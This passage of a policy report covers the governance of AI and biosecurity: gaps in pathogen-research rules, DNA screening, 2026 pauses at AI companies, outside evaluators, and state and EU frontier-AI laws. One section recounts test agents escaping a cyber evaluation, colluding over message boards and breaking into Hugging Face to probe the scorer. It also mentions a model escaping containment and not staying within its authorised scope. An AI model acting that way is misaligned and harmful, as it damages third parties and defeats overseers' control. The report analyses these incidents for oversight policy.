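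This conclusion is compatible with the result of the randomized trial, which tested beginners with older models. It is harder for outsiders to decide how much weight to give the conclusion, because the company that sells the model also wrote the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it. A legislator can read the conclusion but cannot easily check it, partly because publishing some of the evidence would create an information hazard.

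### The gap for purely computational work

The July 2026 ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research applies mainly to work with actual organisms. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless that research involves an "entity of concern", such as a foreign institution on an official list. The exemption explicitly covers developing models and software, and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

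Suppose a university group with a federal grant trains a model to propose virus genomes. The policy does not prohibit the training or the designs. If the group then applies for money to build one of the viruses, the proposal must go through the same classification and review as any other experiment. But the design might already be published by then. Someone with private funding could build it without federal review of the experiment, and the new screening policy would not cover the DNA order. The law on registered pathogens might still apply, depending on what the person made.

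The policy does not explain why a hazardous design should escape review because a computer produced it, even though it elsewhere counts information hazards among the harms that can make an experiment dangerous. There are good reasons to treat computation differently, since a design on a screen cannot infect anyone, many designs would not work, and a broad restriction could catch a large amount of harmless biology. The Trump administration also wants more of this research. According to Nextgov, biotechnology is a priority of its Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to use AI for scientific discovery.

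For now, the policy assigns the problem to a group of federal agencies, which OSTP will convene to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy gives this group no power to stop a project and no deadline for reporting.

### Restricting biological data

Another approach would limit the data used to train design tools. These tools find patterns in large collections of sequences and experimental results, so a model trained without data on dangerous viruses should be worse at designing them. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for its Evo 2 model. Some biosecurity researchers want a more general system that sorts data into access tiers, like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open, but scientists who wanted the most sensitive data, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect a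 virus's spread, would have to prove their identity and work on a secure computer.

Advocates of open science object that vaccine researchers and health agencies need the same data, often urgently. Applications for access take time, and scientists at small institutions or in poorer countries may find it hardest to qualify. Restrictions also make it harder for others to check published results, and they do not remove copies that people already have. The July 2026 policy itself stresses that sharing the results of life-science research is important.

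The last objection is strong against closing old databases but weaker against controls on new, unreleased data. The best case for controls therefore covers only data from new experiments that measure what makes a pathogen more dangerous. Deciding which results qualify would again require specialists.

Congress has so far concentrated on protecting data from theft and attack. Two pairs of bills from September 2026 would have the government treat biotechnology and genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The measures it outlines concern the security of those systems and do not restrict which data AI developers may train on.

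### A fixed list or a general duty

Legislators who want to control these technologies can list exactly what is dangerous or impose a general duty to prevent harm. A list of pathogens is easy to enforce because a company knows what to look for, and a judge with no training in biology can find out whether it looked. But a list of known organisms cannot include a sequence that nobody had designed when the list was written, and AI is likely to produce more such sequences.

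A general duty lasts longer than a list but gives experts more power. Under the July 2026 policy, which no longer relies on lists, much depends on what scientists in the relevant field expect an experiment to produce. NIH's suspension of low-risk projects in 2025 shows that a broad definition can have results far from what politicians intended.

S. 3741 would divide decisions about DNA synthesis screening between Congress and the Commerce Department. Congress would decide who must screen, set the penalties and require a review of the rules at least every two years. The Commerce Department would keep the list of dangerous sequences. It could add new ones provisionally through a fast procedure, which might include software that scans scientific papers. Members of the public could also suggest additions. The sponsors call this a "flexible and agile approach" in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill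 to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

This division of labour matches what each group knows, but most of the important technical choices would happen where few voters could follow them. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the risks of screening policy. The bill requires the department to consult industry experts, and many of the people who understand screening are employed by companies that sell DNA or screening software.

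Legislators could reduce their dependence on these experts by setting targets for results. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Specialists would still design the tests, but a politician can understand such figures, ask each year whether suppliers have met them, and argue about whether they are high enough.

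Publishing the full results would show malicious buyers which suppliers might let an order through, so Monrad and colleagues want enough secrecy to prevent that. The government could publish overall pass rates without naming the companies that failed, but voters would then have to trust officials to deal with those companies.

Any rule that has to keep up with technology needs funding every year. The November 2026 policy makes NIST responsible for the standards, the list and the tests, but only "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the agency will have enough. Congress controls NIST's budget, and its members can decide whether to pay for the testing without understanding virology.

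## AI companies that paused their own work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work on frontier AI for safety reasons. The best-known pauses followed an attack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Like the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work before Asilomar, the companies acted without an outside order, but they were also competing for customers and investors.

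### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer, working alone and without internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

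Agents stuck on their tasks found unintended ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and copied some private code and data.

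The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected OpenAI's automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to help, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in.

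Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope did not include how OpenAI handled the incident. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's account of who knew what.

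### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
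| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | It reported the attack to law enforcement |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and informed the public |
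| 23–25 July | | OpenAI shut down the main model involved and its relatives |

Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. The most damaging decision was probably the one to let the test continue on 27 June. The responders who made it were specialists and had the relevant facts. The OpenAI technical report shows that they had already traced the suspicious activity to agents using a message board. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

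OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

### How a test result becomes a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's danger thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. The April 2025 edition uses the same two levels, "High" and "Critical", for cyber ability as for biology. A High model removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

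An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The board can reverse that decision.

On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra, a model it was developing, might be Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company therefore monitored Astra whenever it used tools and kept many projects paused until they met a stricter security standard. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

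OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in a post called "Path to Astra", and began releasing the model two days later. It reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. A Critical rating only set conditions for release, and the company judged whether it had met them. Under the American pathogen policy of July 2026, by contrast, research in the most dangerous category cannot receive federal money.

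OpenAI can also change the conditions. The 2025 edition of its framework let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The pauses and who ordered them

The companies interrupted both pretraining and reinforcement learning in 2026. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities by teaching it patterns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning, which often follows, rewards the model for good results.

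| When | What the company stopped | Its evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Summer | Anthropic: some cyber tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
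| September | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |
| November – January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | A need for stronger safeguards, with no particular incident |

Each company made its own decision, and most of the evidence came from its own tests and records. Hugging Face's investigation was the main exception. No American regulator had to approve these training runs, so an outsider would have needed a court order or a new law to stop one.

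None of the pauses stopped all development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and product work continued during the August pause, while OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI had already tightened its security before the September pause. A model then found a gap in the filtering of its internet traffic, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several routes to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training after fixing the problems. The company has told more than 100 organisations about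 unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In a November document, OpenAI described the decision as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

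Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days earlier. The delay could cost those shareholders money, though a reputation for caution may help the company sell its products.

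More pauses are possible. In November Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at the two companies about their next models. Some employees said these models were harder to control and that the public might never get some of them. Exame reports that one option was to keep the models inside the laboratories. Anthropic replied that keeping them there would not remove the risk. The Hugging Face attack supports its view, since the main model involved was never meant for release.

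### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic promised in its earlier safety policy to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world might become less safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues described the same competitive problem. TIME quoted Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft. He thought the change was understandable but worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

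Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. The November delay shows that the company is still willing to stop some work voluntarily, but outsiders have less basis under the new policy than under the old one to accuse it of breaking its word if it continues without adequate safeguards.

### Directors and trustees

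Directors and trustees are the people inside these companies most like the lay members of a review body, although they are often prominent in other fields.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial stake in the company some control over it. The trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, but it does not approve individual models. Its members have included the heads of global health charities, a national security specialist and an AI safety researcher. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who co-wrote the paper on preventing mirror life, joined in January 2026. The trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Anthropic's rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

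OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, because it can delay a release until the company deals with its safety concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this authority a condition of accepting OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The committee's chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and a lawyer. Kolter told the Associated Press he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

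OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not publish detailed evidence. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Their formal power to dismiss him was of little use without the support of staff and investors, who could take their skills and money elsewhere.

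In announcing their 2026 pauses, the companies presented the decisions as their own and did not describe any vote by directors or trustees. A board may have influenced a decision in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether its members questioned the technical advice they received or simply accepted it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could instead study the evidence privately and publish their conclusions.

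Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what they cover. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

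Anthropic compares METR's access to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors get their authority from the law and are not chosen by the banks, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end its access. Like outside evaluators at most laboratories, METR can only warn the public about a dangerous training run.

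The exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal because developers currently monitor many models by reading their written reasoning, and new designs might make that harder. Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, say they raised this concern before the company fired them in autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. It also reports that the researchers said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

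Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but it could affect the evaluators' work whoever is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Evaluators who do not know which records to ask for depend heavily on staff to tell them.

OpenAI has run its own pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said the company redacted some of the findings. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations that trace an agent's misbehaviour back to its training. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have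 the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, and wanted the law to require this if companies refused. That would fill the largest gap in the July investigation, which could not examine the company's decisions.

### Should the whole industry slow down?

Amodei now wants a federal law. In a November essay, he proposes that companies assess the risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally, and that a regulator be able to ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

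ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his view, since they show that companies sometimes stop without a general agreement. But OpenAI's main pauses came after its agents had escaped, and Hugging Face had no say in the decision to keep testing them.

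On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to pass a shared limit on their models' ability until they can monitor the models better. He suggested perplexity as the common measure. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

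Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code as log perplexities, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know what they would be and did not propose that range as the limit.

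Each developer uses different data, so their perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. The commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, despite nearly three years of progress between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress, so Pachocki wants to combine it with other measures. Legislators could write such a limit into law, but they would need specialists to choose the measures and access to company data to check the results.

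## AI laws written by legislators

The companies that paused their work in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop and resume. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, few of whom have any training in AI, have passed laws that slightly limit this freedom. The laws rely on four devices: a numerical threshold that determines which companies must comply, a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it, a duty to report serious incidents, and an outside audit. Each device replaces a question for specialists, such as whether a model is dangerous, with one that an official can answer, such as whether a company filed a report on time.

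### From a veto to a common template

California's legislature passed the first major attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and hire an auditor every year. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also proposed a state Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly safety certificates. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models when a smaller specialised one might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

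Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Its three leaders included Cuéllar, the former judge who later joined Anthropic's trust. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the group's findings in a new bill, SB 53, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 considerably before it became law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the changes included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier California Assembly analysis shows that the bill once required annual audits from 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require audits.

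New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws share much of their text.

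| Law | When it applies | Who has the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
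| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 | Same | 72 hours | Yes | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | No, but the regulator can test models itself | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Numerical triggers

A computing threshold lets an official decide whether a law applies by comparing two numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not those the finished model uses to answer. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, that model may also fall outside the law.

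Revenue is easier for outsiders to check than computing power, because companies report revenue to tax authorities and investors, while often only the developer knows how much computing power it used. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York switched from computing power to revenue when it redefined which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A revenue test protects small businesses from the cost of compliance. But a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a very capable model without being subject to the heavier duties.

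The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department can only advise, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it.

### Safety plans

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan covering ten subjects, including how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protect unreleased models from theft, and manage the risks of using models internally. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses nearly the same list but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

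A legislator or journalist can check whether the plan exists and covers all ten subjects, and the attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. But none of the three states sets a level of risk that a plan must meet, so a company can make its plan easier to follow by promising little. A company can also weaken its plan, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

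Under the three laws, the developer decides whether to release a model. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must register and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it operates a frontier model in the state, but officials cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous. None of the three laws prevents a company from releasing a risky model if its published plan allows the release.

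Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but these summaries stay private. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late changes to the bill. So the public might learn little from these laws about a model meant only for internal use, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

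### Incident reports

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
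- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

An official with no technical background can compare the date of a report with the date of an incident, but deciding whether the incident qualifies is harder. Nobody is known to have died in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion, so the attack would most likely count only under the fourth definition. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

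Deadlines also depend on what the company knows. California gives companies 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. The New York wording is better suited to a case like OpenAI's, in which staff had the relevant facts weeks before they understood them.

Members of the public can send in reports too, but they will not be able to read the companies' reports, which are exempt from public records laws. Instead, each state will publish an annual summary without names. California's first is due by 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

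### Outside audits

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from transparency to verification. Under the senate-approved version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must employ or hire people with expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

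The law gives auditors a legal right of access, which METR does not have at Anthropic. For a non-specialist, the most useful part of the auditor's report will be the finding on whether the company "substantially complied" with the law. But the audit tests only whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She was writing about the White House accord, but the question applies equally to Illinois. Strict standards for auditors would probably help established firms such as hers. Still, Illinois requires auditors to be competent but has not created a licence that would show they are.

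Two California bills from 2025 proposed other arrangements. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. People could report misconduct to it, which would help officials identify bad auditors. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certification help a developer defend itself against lawsuits. Private certifiers might attract more expertise than a government office can, but they would compete for developers' business, and developers could favor whichever certificate is easiest to obtain.

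The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, offered developers even more protection from lawsuits. As introduced, it would have freed them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Courts would have lost much of their power to examine whether the protocol was careful enough.

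### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, impose fines, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

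The Commission can therefore act on its own judgement of the danger, which officials in the three American states cannot do. But European citizens may see less of the evidence than Californians do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes developers publish information that the EU Act has them send directly to regulators.

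### One developer under each law

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the American threshold, though pretraining alone would have been below it. The company releases the model in March 2027 in all three states and the EU. Its revenue was $400 million in 2026 and rises to $600 million in 2027. Because the states apply the heavier duties based on the previous year's revenue, those duties begin in 2028.

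| Law | Duties in 2027 | Duties in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a basic report on the model; report incidents within 15 days | Also publish and follow a safety plan, summarise risk tests for each new model, and send the state summaries of internal risks |
| New York | Publish the same basic report; report incidents within 72 hours | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
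| Illinois | Publish the same basic report; report incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
| EU | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The same |

The Illinois audit duty starts 90 days after a company first qualifies as large. A company that qualifies on 1 January 2028, for example, must begin hiring auditors on 31 March.

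The fines for breaking these state rules apply only to large developers. In 2027 the company could miss every incident deadline without risking a fine, although it would still have a duty to report. In 2028, a $1 million fine would be about 0.17 per cent of its revenue, while the EU's 3 per cent fine would be $18 million. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, $1 million would be less than 0.002 per cent, and 3 per cent would be $1.8 billion. The largest developers are therefore more likely to obey the state laws to avoid the bad publicity of a lawsuit than to avoid the fine.

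### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises their four promises:

1. internal controls that track models' behaviour in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers
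2. an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
3. an outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

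If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The accord also calls for an audit of whether the controls work, which is arguably more useful than checking whether a company followed its own plan. But a signatory can miss a deadline or leave without penalty, and Baker Botts' summary lists no duty to publish the auditor's findings. The company in the worked example would have no obligations under the accord unless it signed.

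Other laws could make parts of the accord matter in court. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general might sue a large signatory that claimed to have working controls when it had none. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies, and a federal task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them. In these cases a company would face legal action over what it told the public, not for breaking the accord.

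### Where legislators get their knowledge

State legislators learn a lot from one another. When New York and Illinois copy a definition from California, they don't have to write their own, and companies face fewer conflicting terms. But copying also spreads mistakes, such as a definition of an incident that is too narrow. Outside groups also supply ideas. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) names three advocacy organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53.

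Some legislators have worked in the technology industry, though seldom on AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, is a former sales manager at Google and the software company Workday. In 2026 he proposed a law much like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House told the senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

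Whistleblowers can tell officials what company reports leave out. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection does not cover warnings to journalists, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. Employees in other roles must rely on general whistleblower law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and share those concerns with their directors every quarter.

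Government institutes offer more independent advice. Britain and the United States have bodies that test frontier models, largely through voluntary agreements with developers. New York opened a research centre at Binghamton University in November, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. This is a large sum for a state, but the centre has no track record yet.

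The state office that will use this advice is also new. In September WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that New York's AI office had made its first full-time hire, less than four months before the RAISE Act was to take effect. The office could borrow staff from the Department of Financial Services, and more hires were on the way. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). States might cope better if they shared what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

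### What the companies want

AI companies know their own models best and lobby the people who regulate them, but they do not all want the same laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI backed the Illinois law while an industry trade group opposed it, according to da Costa's article on a gadget review site, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

A large developer may support such laws because it believes in them, and it may also expect them to add little cost. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly obliged them to continue and made their rivals do the same. Company support is therefore weak evidence that a law is good, but it does not show that the law is bad.

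The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one national standard for AI. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Even a legislator who doesn't understand AI can see that nearly the whole figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

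Lobbying does not always succeed. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### Too early or too late

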